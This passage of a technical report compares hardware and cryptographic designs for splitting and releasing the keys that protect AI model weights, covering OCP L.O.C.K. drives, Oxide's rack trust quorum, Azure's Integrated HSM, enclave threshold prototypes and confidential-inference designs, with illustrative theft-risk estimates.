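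The standard explicitly addresses a different attack, in which someone with a stolen administrator password replaces a party's access key with their own during setup. To detect this, the party sends the drive its access key, encrypted, along with a nonce, and the drive returns a hash of the condition's name, the key and the nonce. A correct hash shows that the party's key is in place. The party should run this test after the drive has tied the media key to the condition and before anyone writes the model to the drive.

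A drive can follow the standard without containing Caliptra, and the protection may then be weaker. The drive's certificate must lead back to its manufacturer, but it may rely on a simple device certificate from the factory, which shows that the drive is genuine but not what firmware it runs. The standard also lets a drive support just one access condition. A developer who wants two outside parties to consent has to check how many conditions the drive allows for each key, and whether it uses L.O.C.K. internally.

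### Every party has a veto

L.O.C.K. requires consent from all n parties, like an XOR split. If one party is offline after a power cut, nobody can read the data. If a party permanently loses its access key, the data can't be recovered once the drive disables that party's access condition. The party can set up a new access key, but the Trusted Computing Group deliberately provides no way to attach an existing media key to a different set of conditions. If each party has a 0.05 chance of permanently losing its key, as in the earlier illustration, the chance of losing the data is 0.14 with three parties and 0.23 with five.

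A developer could create a t-of-n threshold outside the drive by splitting one access key into Shamir shares. With a 2-of-3 split, any two holders could send their shares to a machine that rebuilds the access key and seals it to the drive. That machine would briefly hold the whole access key, so it should be an enclave or an HSM that checks the drive's certificate itself. Leaking the access key would be less serious than leaking the weight key, because the thief would also need the drive and its other keys.

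Another way is to store the model three times, in separate regions of the drive, and tie each region's media key to a different pair of parties. Any two parties could then open one copy. This needs no new firmware and never puts a whole access key in a shared place, but the one-terabyte model would take up three terabytes.

Caliptra could also combine the shares itself. The access keys already pass through its firmware's memory, so new firmware could accept two sealed Shamir shares and calculate the access key from them. L.O.C.K. has no command for this, so the Caliptra project would have to add one.

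### The drive returns plaintext

Once the engine has the media key, the drive decrypts any data the server requests and returns it in plaintext. An intruder who controls the server's operating system can therefore copy the model from an unlocked L.O.C.K. drive as easily as from an ordinary one. Hiding the media key from the drive's firmware doesn't prevent this, because the intruder doesn't need the key. Microsoft presents L.O.C.K. as protection for data at rest and relies on enclaves with encrypted memory for data in use.

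L.O.C.K. therefore helps protect model weights from someone who steals a drive, buys a discarded one or intercepts one on its way to be repaired. A developer could also encrypt the weights under a separate key before storing them. The unlocked drive would then return only ciphertext, and a thief would have to get past both layers of encryption. But the recipient would still need the weight key to run the model, so the problem of releasing that key safely would remain.

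### What an accelerator would need

To extend this protection to a running model, the GPU or other accelerator would need its own decryption engine between its memory and arithmetic circuits. The weights would stay encrypted in memory, and the engine would decrypt them just before each calculation. A key block such as Caliptra would collect the parties' consent and write the weight key directly into the engine, over a path that neither the accelerator's firmware nor the server could read.

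For an accelerator that reads weights at four terabytes per second, the engine would have to decrypt 250 billion AES blocks every second. Caliptra's own AES engine can decrypt about 5 million per second at the earlier estimate of 76 cycles per block, so the accelerator would need the equivalent of nearly 50,000 such engines. Decrypting the weights only once, as they arrive from the server, would be much easier. But the accelerator's memory would then hold them in plaintext, or encrypted under a general memory key that works for any program allowed to read that memory.

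A fast engine would have the same weakness as the drive if a program on the accelerator could read the decrypted weights and send them to the server. The key block would have to check which program was running before it released the weight key. The hardware would also have to stop other programs from reading the weights through the engine, and the approved program would have to return only the model's answers. If the model were spread across eight accelerators, the parties would need to check all eight.

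As of early December 2026, no vendor appears to have published such a design. The nearest work is a protocol from engineers at Marvell and Altera that would make Caliptra the only source of data keys for many circuits on a chip, including those that encrypt memory, network traffic and PCIe connections. CHIPS Alliance describes a small sending circuit that encrypts each key for one receiver, using a secret derived from a random number made at startup and another secret built into the hardware. An earlier talk in the program for CHIPS Alliance's April 2026 sessions covered sending these keys between separate pieces of silicon in the same package, which would be useful for large AI chips built this way.

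The organizers planned to release version 1.0 of the protocol in October 2026. The protocol could provide the private path for the key, but the published summaries mention neither multi-party consent nor an engine for model weights. A memory-encryption circuit that received its key this way would still decrypt data for any program with permission to read it.

Requirements for data-center equipment are also moving toward encrypted memory. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes OCP requirements that accelerators have a root of trust and hardware memory encryption. Its examples of suitable memory encryption, from Intel and AMD, protect against someone who removes a memory module, but they don't keep the weights from software already running on the machine.

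## Oxide racks and Azure servers as systems in service

L.O.C.K. has no published record of service yet, but customers already use two related systems. Oxide, which sells complete racks of servers, splits a secret among the servers in each rack. Microsoft puts its own HSM chip in each new Azure server. Both systems protect general data-center keys, and neither company built its system for model weights.

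### What Oxide's rack secret unlocks

Oxide calls a server a sled, and a full rack has 32. The U.2 drives at the front of each sled, up to 320 in a rack, store customers' data and the database that runs the rack. Smaller M.2 drives inside the sled store its software and local settings.

After a power cut, the rack has to decrypt the U.2 drives before it can connect to the outside world, so nobody can type in a password remotely. Oxide wanted a rack in an unstaffed data center to restart by itself, but it also wanted the data to stay unreadable to a thief who took some drives or a few sleds. Storing the whole key on each sled would have let the rack restart but would not have protected the data from such a thief.

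Each rack therefore has a 32-byte rack secret, which Oxide splits among the sleds by Shamir sharing. The arithmetic uses GF(256), a number system with one element for each possible value of a byte. Addition is XOR, and multiplication works as in AES. Each byte of the secret gets its own random polynomial. Oxide chose GF(256) because it is fast and its calculations take the same time whatever the secret is, which closes one side channel.

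According to Oxide's *Has anybody seen my keys?*, once a sled has rebuilt the secret, it combines it with each drive's maker, model and serial number to derive a separate 256-bit key for every drive. That key unwraps another key, which the ZFS file system uses to encrypt the drive's contents. The database on the drives contains further keys, including those for customers' storage volumes. Oxide decided against self-encrypting drives partly because it didn't trust the makers' implementations, the same concern that led cloud companies to L.O.C.K.

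The threshold is half the number of sleds plus one. A rack of 32 needs 17 shares, so it still unlocks with 15 sleds missing, and a thief with 16 shares learns nothing. A higher threshold would resist theft better, but it would also raise the risk that too few sleds survive to unlock the rack, in which case the data is lost for good. Oxide considered letting customers choose the threshold, then settled on a fixed rule because few of them know this kind of key well.

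### The root of trust vouches for the sled

Each sled has a root of trust, which is a microcontroller from the chipmaker NXP and not a Caliptra or OpenTitan design. The chip derives its identity key from tiny random variations in its own silicon, and the private key never leaves it. During manufacturing, Oxide signs a certificate that ties the key to the sled's serial number. A sled that is starting up gets a share from another sled as follows:

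1. The two sleds open an encrypted connection using TLS, the protocol that also protects websites. Each sled's main processor asks its root of trust to sign its side of the exchange.
2. Each sled checks that the other's certificate leads back to Oxide.
3. The sleds exchange signed measurements of their software and compare them with the approved fingerprints.
4. The sled with the share checks that the other's serial number is on the rack's list of members.
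5. It sends its share over the encrypted connection.

Without the fourth step, a thief could plug a tampered Oxide sled into the rack and collect enough shares to rebuild the secret.

The root of trust holds the keys that identify the sled but never holds the share, which is an unencrypted file on the sled's M.2 drive. The sled agent, a program on the main processor, collects shares from other sleds, rebuilds the secret in ordinary memory, unlocks the drives and erases the secret. Engineer Andrew Stone recalled on Oxide and Friends, the company's podcast, that Oxide had first expected to store keys in the root of trust and have it take part in the exchange between sleds. The company dropped that plan after a long attempt to adapt an existing protocol. Oxide's racks are therefore good evidence that roots of trust can authenticate share holders, but they provide no evidence about using roots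 of trust to store the shares.

Because the shares are stored unencrypted, a thief who collected M.2 drives from 17 sleds could rebuild the secret and read any U.2 drives stolen from the same rack. Oxide's key document calls this infeasible without significant time and disruption, but Stone said that the drives would fit in a pocket and that removing each one takes about 30 seconds. At that rate, 17 sleds would take less than nine minutes. Each removal would shut down a sled, which should raise an alarm, but at an unstaffed site the thief might be gone before anyone arrived.

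Oxide plans to close this gap by sealing each share, which means encrypting it so that only a sled with the right root of trust can decrypt it. A thief would then have to take 17 whole sleds and start them up. The root of trust would come much closer to being a holder of the share, although the sled agent would still combine the decrypted shares on the main processor.

Sealing wouldn't help against an attacker who takes over a running sled. Every sled rebuilds the whole secret when it starts, and the signed measurements cover only what it loaded at startup. The attacker could apparently ask the other sleds for their shares again and then calculate the key for every drive in the rack. Raising the threshold wouldn't help, because the other sleds would still accept the compromised sled as a legitimate member. If each of the 32 sleds had an independent 0.05 chance of a break-in each year, the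 illustrative figure used earlier, the chance of at least one break-in in a year would be about 0.81.

### The version that shipped first

When Oxide was preparing its first racks in 2022, the attested connections and the factory software for issuing certificates weren't ready. Shipping unencrypted drives and adding encryption later would have required customers to copy all their data, because ZFS can't encrypt existing data in place.

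Oxide's *Disk Encryption Keys at Rack Shipment* ranks four kinds of theft: some drives, one working sled, fewer sleds than the threshold, and more sleds than the threshold. Before it shipped racks, Oxide built protection against the first three, which it called the "low-rent trust quorum". It split the rack secret, but the sleds sent their shares over unencrypted connections and didn't check who requested them. Anyone on the rack's startup network could listen for shares or request them. That network doesn't extend outside the rack, so an attacker first needed physical access to the rack or control of a machine inside it.

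The secret was also permanent, and Stone compared it to "a password you can never change". Oxide created 255 shares at the start and gave each sled some spares, encrypted under the rack secret, so that sleds could join later. When a new sled requested a share, an existing sled rebuilt the secret and decrypted a spare. Removing a sled also removed its spares, so a rack that replaced its sleds one by one would eventually run out of them.

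Oxide introduced the full trust quorum, with attested connections and replaceable secrets, in version 19 of its software in 2026. Version 23, dated September 18 (Oxide, 2026), was still the latest in late November. Oxide's *Release notes* list no new trust quorum features in versions 20 to 23, so the shares were probably still unencrypted on the M.2 drives.

A patch to version 23 updated rustls, the software library Oxide chose for connections between sleds, to fix vulnerabilities in the handling of TLS certificates. It is unclear from the notes whether the vulnerabilities affected the exchange of shares. But all the sleds in a rack run the same software, so a serious flaw in this library could cause every holder to fail in the same way.

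### A new secret for every change of members

The refresh method of Herzberg and colleagues changes the shares and keeps the secret. Oxide instead creates a new rack secret whenever a sled joins or leaves:

1. One sled collects enough shares to rebuild the old secret. It generates a new secret and splits it among the new members.
2. It encrypts the old secret under a key derived from the new one and sends each member this encrypted copy along with a new share.
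3. Once enough members have stored the message, the rack's control software makes the change final. "Enough" means the threshold plus a margin for sleds that might fail in the meantime.
4. Each sled rebuilds the new secret, uses it to recover the old one, and rewraps the keys of its own drives.

A removed sled gets no new share, and the remaining members refuse its requests. A sled that was off during the change can calculate its own share from the others' shares, because interpolation can find any point on the polynomial, not just the secret at x = 0. In the earlier example with the prime 17, suppose holder 2 has lost its share. For x = 2, the multipliers for holders 1 and 3 are both 9. The sum is 9 × 16 + 9 × 9 = 225, which leaves a remainder of 4, holder 2's original share.

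A new secret replaces the key that wraps each drive's ZFS key but leaves the ZFS key itself unchanged, so the rack doesn't have to re-encrypt its data. Oxide argues that the new secret protects new data even if a removed sled had leaked the old one. This is only partly true, because an attacker who had already unwrapped a drive's ZFS key could steal the drive and use the key to read new data on it. A model developer who rewrapped a stolen weight key would have the same problem.

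Old shares can also remain on the M.2 drives after a change. Oxide considers this a very minor issue and suggests deleting files older than the last two completed changes. Herzberg and colleagues' protocol is stricter and requires each holder to erase its old share at every refresh.

### Tests against failure and tests against attack

Oxide wrote a formal specification of the protocol and tested the software with many random failures and message orders. Some of the hardest problems came from interruptions. When a sled changes a drive's key, for example, it also has to label the drive with the number of the secret behind the new key. A crash between these two steps could leave the drive with the wrong label and make its data unreachable. Oxide's engineers combined the two changes into a single step and added a fallback that tries the earlier keys.

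Oxide's racks show that a company can sell a split-key system that restarts unattended and replaces its members without re-encrypting everything. Developing it took Oxide more than four years, from the first discussions to the full version.

Years of service can't show that the system would stop a capable attacker. The protocol for changing members assumes that every sled follows it correctly, and Oxide's tests concentrated on crashes and lost messages, not on sleds that send false information. In its design document, Oxide still recommends outside reviews of the Shamir software and the whole protocol. The lack of any known theft is also weak evidence, because a skilled thief might copy the data without leaving a trace.

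### Azure's Integrated HSM

A program that uses a central HSM has to send every request over the network or, if the policy allows, have the key released into its own memory, where it is less safe. Russinovich (2024), in *Securing Azure infrastructure with silicon innovation*, presented the Integrated HSM as a way to avoid this choice. The chip is in the same server as the program and gives each workload a separate partition. The program can have the chip encrypt, decrypt or sign data in that partition but can't read the key.

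This protects a key from malicious software that searches the server's memory and from anyone who gets a crash dump, a copy of memory that a computer saves when it fails. An intruder who takes over the program can still use its keys, but only while they control it.

Kelly describes the chip as a key cache that works alongside the central HSM service. According to Microsoft's *Azure integrated hardware security module overview*, the cached keys don't survive a restart of the virtual machine. The chip therefore can't store a key share for years by itself, and the central service would have to hold it long term. A chip in the recipient's own server would also be a poor holder, because an intruder on that server could ask the chip to use the share.

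The overview lists ECDH among the chip's functions, so the chip might be able to compute partial decryptions, but it is unclear from the list whether a program can read the result. The list includes no post-quantum methods. The chip imports wrapped keys using 2,048-bit RSA, which is as vulnerable to a future quantum computer as elliptic-curve wrapping.

### Binding the chip to a confidential virtual machine

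An ordinary connection between a virtual machine and the HSM passes through hardware and software that the cloud operator controls. A malicious hypervisor could pose as the HSM or read the data the HSM returns. Microsoft says the chip supports TDISP, an industry standard that addresses this. Under TDISP, the confidential virtual machine checks the device's attestation and sets up an encrypted link to it. The device locks its settings so that the hypervisor can't change them unnoticed. The virtual machine starts using the device only after these steps.

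The service customers could buy was more limited. As of May 2026, Microsoft's overview listed confidential virtual machines as unsupported. The chip worked only with Trusted Launch machines, which check their startup software but don't encrypt their memory to protect it from the cloud operator. Customers also needed Windows and one of a few general-purpose machine types, none of which has the GPUs a large model needs. Microsoft may have added support since then, but a model developer should still confirm that the binding works on the exact machine they plan to rent.

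### Open firmware and certification

In April 2026, Microsoft published the chip's firmware and an independent audit report from an Open Compute Project review program. It also announced plans to release the driver and the rest of the software, and to start a working group that would cover the hardware too. Russinovich and Dighe (2026) made another announcement on October 13 in *Open-source Integrated HSM for hardware security*.

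Open firmware lets outsiders look for flaws without relying on Microsoft's description. A customer still needs attestation to know that a particular chip is running the published version, and reading the firmware won't reveal flaws in the circuits. Before treating the chip as fully open, a developer should check which hardware design files are public.

Microsoft's overview says the chips meet FIPS 140-3 Level 3 but doesn't name a certificate. Microsoft's announcements in 2024 and 2025 used the phrase "designed to meet", and the one in April 2026 used "engineered to meet". A chip can be designed to meet the standard without being certified, because certification requires an accredited laboratory to test the module and a government program to approve the result. The 2025 announcement, *Microsoft Azure Introduces Azure Integrated HSM* (simranparkhe, 2025), called the HSMs in Azure's central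 service "validated" but didn't use that word for the new chip. Without a certificate number, a developer should treat Level 3 as a design goal.

### Why the weights are still exposed

Keeping the weight key inside an Integrated HSM would not make the decrypted weights any safer, because they would still have to go to the GPUs. An intruder who controlled whatever system received them could copy them from memory or have the HSM decrypt the encrypted weights again.

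Keeping a key inside an HSM is much more useful for signing than for decrypting model weights. An intruder who takes over a server can sign false documents only until the owner regains control. Model weights don't change from day to day, so an intruder who gets them decrypted once has everything of lasting value. The HSM would still stop the intruder from taking the key and later using it to decrypt other files, such as a newer version of the model, but a developer can get much the same benefit by using a different key for each version.

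### Restarts, losses, insiders and theft

The table compares the two systems on four practical problems, using a full rack of 32 sleds for Oxide.

| | Oxide's trust quorum | Azure's Integrated HSM |
|---|---|---|
| Restart without a person | Sleds exchange shares and unlock their drives | Software must load the keys again from elsewhere |
| Loss of a device | Rack can lose 15 sleds and still unlock | Only cached copies are lost if the central service has the originals |
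| Insider access | Control of one running sled may expose the rack secret | Control of a virtual machine allows use of its keys but not copying |
| Theft of hardware | 16 sleds reveal nothing; M.2 drives from 17 reveal the secret | Cached keys don't survive a restart; the chip also detects tampering |

If a rack can restart without human help, a thief who steals the whole rack can restart it too. Oxide excludes this case from its threat model and relies on the rack's weight and the data center's guards. A developer could keep the holders of a model key's shares in different buildings, so that nobody could steal enough of them in one place. The recipient would then need a working network connection to load the model.

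Azure's arrangement already depends on the network if the keys come from the central service. An outage of that service could keep a restarted program from getting its keys, and someone who stole the program's login might be able to use them. Administrators are also a risk for Oxide, because someone with permission to add sleds could admit a modified one. Oxide's design document leaves open how the sleds should authenticate the control software that orders membership changes.

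Each system also depends heavily on one company. Oxide makes every sled, signs every certificate and writes the software that all the sleds run. Microsoft designs the HSM, writes its firmware, and operates the servers and the central service. A developer who splits a model key into a 2-of-3 set should therefore count a whole Oxide rack as one holder, and Azure's central service with all its chips as one holder.

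## Enclaves as share holders and key recipients in designs for AI models

Oxide keeps its shares in ordinary files and rebuilds the rack secret in ordinary memory. Researchers have built prototypes that instead keep each share inside an enclave and compute with it there. These prototypes deal mainly with the share holders. Companies have published designs for delivering a key to the enclave that runs an AI model, but most of these designs cover only the recipient. EigenAI, a platform for checking the outputs of language models, covers both holders and recipients. It splits a key and releases the shares to enclaves that run a model.

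### Threshold decryption in SGX enclaves

In ordinary threshold decryption, much of the work is checking the holders' answers. Each holder attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it used the right share, without revealing the share. Haller and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology replaced this proof with the enclave signatures described earlier, which reduces the work of checking one answer from eight elliptic-curve multiplications to two.

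The SpliTEE software was tested on 20 servers with Intel's SGX, whose enclaves each contain a single program rather than a whole virtual machine. The smallest group had a 2-of-3 threshold and the largest 65-of-129. The table compares each design's speed with that of threshold cryptography without enclaves.

| Operation | Whole key in every enclave | One share in each enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Decryption | 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast | 1.2 to 2.5 times as fast |
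| Signing | 20.7 to 27.5 times as fast | 2.2 to 4 times as fast |

The whole-key design helps signing far more than decryption because an enclave with the whole key can use a simpler and faster kind of signature. Unwrapping a weight key requires decryption, which splitting the key slows only a little, and in groups of 33 or more the split-key version was slightly faster.

Neither gain matters much to a model developer, because the operations take milliseconds while loading a terabyte of weights takes minutes. The better reason to split the key is still that breaking one enclave exposes only one share.

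If a broken enclave signs false answers, the recipient's search for a working combination can be slow. A 17-of-33 threshold allows more than a billion combinations. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that this search takes a lot of computation but didn't time it.

The timings also leave out setup, in which the enclaves check one another's attestation and jointly generate the key. Leaving it out is reasonable for a group that sets itself up once and then performs millions of operations. But a model's share holders would answer few requests, and each could come from a newly started recipient with new evidence to check. That check could easily take longer than the decryption. Since every server in the test used SGX, a serious flaw in SGX could expose all the shares at once.

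### Forty participants on four machines

Rezabek, Glas and colleagues (2026), in *RSS*, tested three threshold signature schemes in confidential virtual machines on local hardware and on Google Cloud, using Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Like decryption, signing requires a holder to compute with its share and send out only the result.

With 40 participants, signing took tens of milliseconds and joint key generation took seconds. Running the software in confidential virtual machines added little overhead. The key generation time also roughly indicates how long refreshing shares would take, because in both procedures every holder sends a value to every other holder, which is 1,560 values for 40 holders. If a refresh takes about as long as key generation, a group of this size could refresh its shares every week, taking only seconds each time.

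The 40 participants ran on four hosts. This setup is a fair test of speed, but a thief who broke into one host could get about ten shares, so the developer should count such a group as four holders when assessing security.

Rezabek and colleagues state that their results assume normal operation. They didn't test the complete process by which a machine proves its identity before it receives a share, protection against a host that restores old stored data, or protection against participants that cheat. Without protection against the host restoring old data, an attacker could put back an encrypted share from before a refresh, as in the replay described earlier for Caliptra.

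### Moving shares away from a broken enclave

Processor makers regularly announce flaws in their enclaves, so a long-lived group of holders needs a way to replace members. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *TeeDAO*, built a system that does this for three enclave technologies: Intel's SGX and TDX, and CSV, from the Chinese chipmaker Hygon. It replaces a member as follows:

1. Each member regularly downloads the makers' signed lists of flawed versions and compares them with the versions that the other members have reported.
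2. If a list covers a current member, the group's leader proposes to remove that member and attaches the evidence.
3. Every member checks the evidence and votes. Neither the leader nor an outside administrator can change the group alone.
4. The remaining members move the secret to a new set of shares, which makes the removed member's share useless.
5. Once its owner has repaired the machine, it can present new evidence and apply to rejoin.

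Oxide's sleds rebuild the whole secret when the membership changes, which the members in Xu and colleagues' scheme never do. The simplest way to avoid rebuilding it is for each old holder to split its own share among the new holders. In the earlier example with the prime 17, the secret is 11, and holders 1 and 3 have the shares 16 and 9. Suppose they hand over to two new devices, holders 4 and 5. Holder 1 splits its share with a random slope of 5, sending 2 to holder 4 and 7 to holder 5. Holder 3 uses a random slope of 1, sending 13 to holder 4 and 14 to holder 5.

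Each new holder combines the values it received using the same multipliers as before, 10 and 8. Holder 4 calculates 10 × 2 + 8 × 13 = 124, which leaves 5. Holder 5 calculates 10 × 7 + 8 × 14 = 182, which leaves 12. Combining these new shares with the multipliers for holders 4 and 5, which are 5 and 13, gives 5 × 5 + 13 × 12 = 181, which leaves 11, the original secret. No device had to calculate 11 during the handover. Xu and colleagues use a more elaborate protocol, COBRA, which also lets members detect false contributions.

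In tests with 61 members, TeeDAO stored and retrieved data up to 1.8 times as fast as an earlier system built on COBRA. It took less than 18 percent longer to compute jointly on split secrets than ordinary software for such computations.

Speed tests don't show whether mixing different enclaves makes the secret safer. Xu and colleagues assume that flaws in different enclave implementations are unrelated, and count each version of a technology as a separate implementation. This is optimistic because two versions of SGX share much of their design, and TDX relies on an SGX enclave to sign its attestation evidence.

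A TeeDAO group also needs at least four technologies to survive a flaw that opens every enclave of one kind. Its members have to agree on each change even when some of them cheat and the network is slow, so a group needs 3t + 1 members to tolerate t broken ones. Any t + 1 shares reveal the secret. With 61 members, t is 20, and 21 shares are enough. If the group uses only three technologies, at least one of them must account for 21 or more members, and such a flaw in that technology would expose the secret. AMD's would be an obvious fourth, but Hygon's processors derive from an AMD design, so the two might share flaws.

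Attestation can't reveal a flaw the maker doesn't know about. TeeDAO removes a vulnerable member only after the maker publishes the problem, so until then the secret is safe only if a thief hasn't broken too many members. Its attestation rules also govern who may join the group, but not who may read a secret. In the basic read operation, the client itself collects t + 1 shares and rebuilds the secret. A developer who stored a weight key this way would have to add a check on the recipient.

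The messaging service Signal already mixes different vendors' enclaves in practice. According to Xu and colleagues, its key-recovery system splits users' secrets among enclaves from Intel, AMD and Amazon, run by different cloud providers. That arrangement is static, whereas TeeDAO is meant for groups whose members change.

### EigenAI's split key

On EigenAI, an operator runs a language model for a customer and publishes an encrypted record of the prompt and the answer. Anyone who suspects cheating can demand that a committee of verifiers run the model again. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe how the verifiers get the key to the record. The platform has one private key, which it splits t-of-n among key services that the verifiers operate. When someone challenges an answer, each member of the committee does the following:

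1. It starts an enclave with the approved software and sends the enclave's evidence to the key services.
2. Each key service checks the evidence and sends its share over an encrypted connection.
3. The enclave rebuilds the private key in its memory, decrypts the record and runs the model on the same prompt.
4. It compares its answer with the published one, votes, and erases the key.

This design is close to the running example, in that several holders each check the recipient before releasing a share. The main difference is that the key protects prompts and answers rather than weights. It protects only the published copy of a prompt, because the operator's machine has to process the prompt when it first runs the model.

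The whole key appears in the enclave of every committee member, so a committee of 20 gives a thief 20 places to attack. Since the encrypted records are public, a thief who gets the key can read every record made with it, including those nobody has challenged. EigenAI limits the damage by replacing the key periodically and refusing to release shares of retired keys, but a thief who already has a retired key can still read the records made with it.

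Threshold decryption would fit this use better, because a thief in one verifier's enclave would then get only the disputed record.

Alves and colleagues do not name an HSM or root of trust as a holder in their account of the key services. Their main experiment, 10,000 runs on NVIDIA H100 GPUs, tested whether repeated runs gave identical answers, so it provides no evidence about how well the key services would withstand an attack.

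### Where Pattern Labs and Anthropic would put the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) deals with the weights themselves. Pattern Labs is an AI security company. The basic design follows the release steps described earlier, but a single key service has the whole weight key. The developer can put this service in one of three places:

- **The cloud provider's own key service.** This is the most convenient choice. But a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the release policy and decrypt the weights, and the provider itself may be able to bypass the policy.
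- **A machine that the developer controls.** This keeps the policy out of the provider's reach. The developer then has to build a secure key service, check attestation correctly and protect a connection over an outside network.
- **The enclave that runs the model.** The key never leaves the enclave, so there is no release step to attack. But some enclaves have no permanent storage, and one that keeps the key only in memory has to run continuously.

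Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's recommendations for its two highest security levels as effectively requiring the third choice, because the recommendations call for the weight key to stay isolated inside an enclave. That would leave no role for separate share holders. As a possible compromise, the enclave could generate the key, split it, and send each share to a different holder, encrypted for that holder. No outside device would have the whole key, and the enclave could recover it after a power cut. It is unclear whether this would satisfy the recommendations, since a thief could still rebuild the key by breaking into enough holders.

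Although the design never splits the key, several of its precautions apply to a group of holders. One is to keep the key service offline except when a recipient needs to load the model. With a 2-of-3 split, taking any two holders offline would have the same effect.

If a developer replaces an enclave program because of a security flaw but leaves the old program's fingerprint on the approved list, an attacker can start the old program, exploit the flaw and collect the key. A threshold gives some protection, but only while enough holders have up-to-date lists. In a 2-of-3 set, two holders with old lists are enough to release the key.

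The computers that build the enclave program are also a shared point of failure for the holders. If a thief can insert malicious code there, the developer may add the malicious program's fingerprint to every holder's list, and the holders will all release their shares to that program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical program. Whoever manages each holder could then build the program separately and compare fingerprints before approving it.

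### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026 for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own machines. Its platform chief, Imran Siddique, describes the format in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. A manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the software and hardware evidence that a recipient must present. It is signed by the developer and a "custodian", who operates a key broker. The broker checks the recipient's evidence against the manifest and sends the key, encrypted so that only that recipient can decrypt it.

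The two signatures show that the developer and the custodian jointly approve the policy, but the custodian's broker alone holds the whole key, and an intruder who took over that broker could ignore the manifest. Splitting the key would give both parties technical control over it. Each could run a broker with one XOR share, and the recipient would have to pass both brokers' checks before it could decrypt the model.

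The manifest also requires the recipient to renew its permission at set intervals. If it can't, it must stop answering users and erase the key. This helps when the developer discovers a flaw in the approved software and wants honest recipients to stop using it. It doesn't stop an intruder who already controls a recipient, because the recipient's own software must erase the key. That software should also erase the decrypted weights, which remain in memory after the key is gone.

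Tests so far have shown more about how the software works than about the protection it provides. In Siddique's demonstration, which used made-up attestation evidence, the broker released a placeholder key to a program with an approved fingerprint and refused a program with a different one. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public suite's 91 checks also use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence.

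OPAQUE reports that it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two companies' clouds. This leaves unclear whether any single test covered a GPU and its server together, as a large model would require. Pogorelec points out that a broker can't distinguish a signature made by a genuine chip from one made with a key that an attacker has extracted from the chip, and even a complete test wouldn't change that.

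### Tracing the key through each design

The table follows the key in the three designs for AI.

| | Where the key is stored | Who checks the recipient | Where the whole key appears | Root of trust or HSM as share holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenAI | Split among the verifiers' key services | Each key service | In the enclave of every verifier on the committee | None named |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | In one key service | That service | In the service and in the enclave that runs the model | None; the key isn't split |
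| Weight Custody Manifest | In the custodian's broker | The broker | In the broker and in the enclave that runs the model | None; the key isn't split |

Neither these designs nor the three prototypes use Caliptra or OpenTitan to hold a key share. The prototypes' holders are all enclaves. An HSM could still help store a whole key, since cloud key services commonly use HSMs internally. OCP L.O.C.K. is the closest published use of Caliptra.

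### Enclaves compared with smaller devices as holders

The prototypes demonstrate that an enclave can do things that would be hard on a root of trust. It has enough memory to run a complete protocol for generating, refreshing and moving shares, and it can download new revocation lists through its host's network connection. Its owner can also update its release policy easily.

Easy updates are also a danger, because anyone who can approve a new program can approve one that gives away the share. TeeDAO addresses this by having its members vote on changes. With three holders, a simpler option is for a different person or company to approve each holder's software.

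The enclave's main weakness is still how much it may have in common with the recipient, including the manufacturer's signing keys, side channels in the processor's design and the weak physical protection of an ordinary server. A developer can reduce the overlap by running the holder on another make of processor and in another building.

### When a mixed set helps

The mixed set suggested earlier combines one enclave, one root of trust and one HSM. Devices this different are unlikely to share a hardware flaw, but all three could still accept forged evidence from the recipient's make of processor.

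A second approval of the recipient, such as the deployment system's signature described earlier, would close this gap.

The next table estimates the yearly chance that a thief gets the key from a 2-of-3 set. As before, each holder has an illustrative 0.05 chance of being broken on its own, and each technology has a 0.02 chance of a failure that opens every device of that kind. Such a failure in the recipient's make of processor also lets the thief forge evidence. The last column assumes the second approval always works. The figures exclude theft from the recipient itself.

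| Holders | Evidence alone is enough | Second approval required |
|---|---|---|
| Three enclaves of the recipient's make | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Two enclaves of the recipient's make and an HSM | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| One enclave of another make, a root of trust and an HSM | 0.033 | 0.014 |

If evidence alone is enough, the mixed set is slightly worse than three enclaves of the recipient's make. A failure of the recipient's technology exposes the developer in either case, and the mixed set adds three more technologies that can fail. If a second approval is also required, mixing roughly halves the risk. Replacing only one of the three enclaves with an HSM doesn't help, because the two remaining enclaves can still fail together and reach the threshold.

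The table probably understates the value of a second approval for similar holders. It treats forging evidence and opening the holders' enclaves as one event, but a thief might extract a signing key from a server they bought and still be unable to break into the holders' servers. In that case, a second approval would protect all three arrangements.

The holders in a mixed set can also be less independent than they appear if the enclave that holds one share is the only verifier for the other two holders. A thief who compromises that enclave gets its share and can approve a false recipient to get the other two. The verifiers should therefore run on separate machines from the holders.

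The devices also have to support the same cryptography. SpliTEE's decryption uses the elliptic curve Curve25519, so a group that included Caliptra would need a version for P-384. The HSM would have to support partial decryption as well. HSM makers have some experience with joint computation. EconoTimes' *Thales Hardware Anchors Blockstream's New Institutional Custody Service* reported in November 2026 on a cryptocurrency service that combines joint computation with HSMs.

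Raw Shamir shares are easier to use across different kinds of device, because each device only has to store a short secret and encrypt it for an approved recipient. But they don't provide fresh consent, and the HSM and the root of trust probably can't run a refresh protocol without custom code. The developer could instead periodically generate a new long-term secret, split it, rewrap the weight key with it and have the holders delete their old shares. The machine that did this would briefly hold both the new secret and the weight key, so it would need as much protection as a recipient.

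## Audits and laboratory tests of the root-of-trust chips

The risk calculations so far use an illustrative 0.05 chance that any given share holder is broken in a year. Published tests of Caliptra and OpenTitan show what reviewers have tried, how much access and effort it took, and whether success would give a thief a key share, a signing key or only a way to stop the chip from working. They don't provide a measured figure to replace the 0.05.

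### What the designers set out to resist

Two kinds of physical attack matter most. In a side-channel attack, an attacker records the chip's power use or radio emissions while it computes with a secret, then uses statistics to work out the secret from many recordings. In a fault attack, an attacker briefly disturbs the chip so that it skips or misreads an instruction, such as the one that rejects unsigned firmware.

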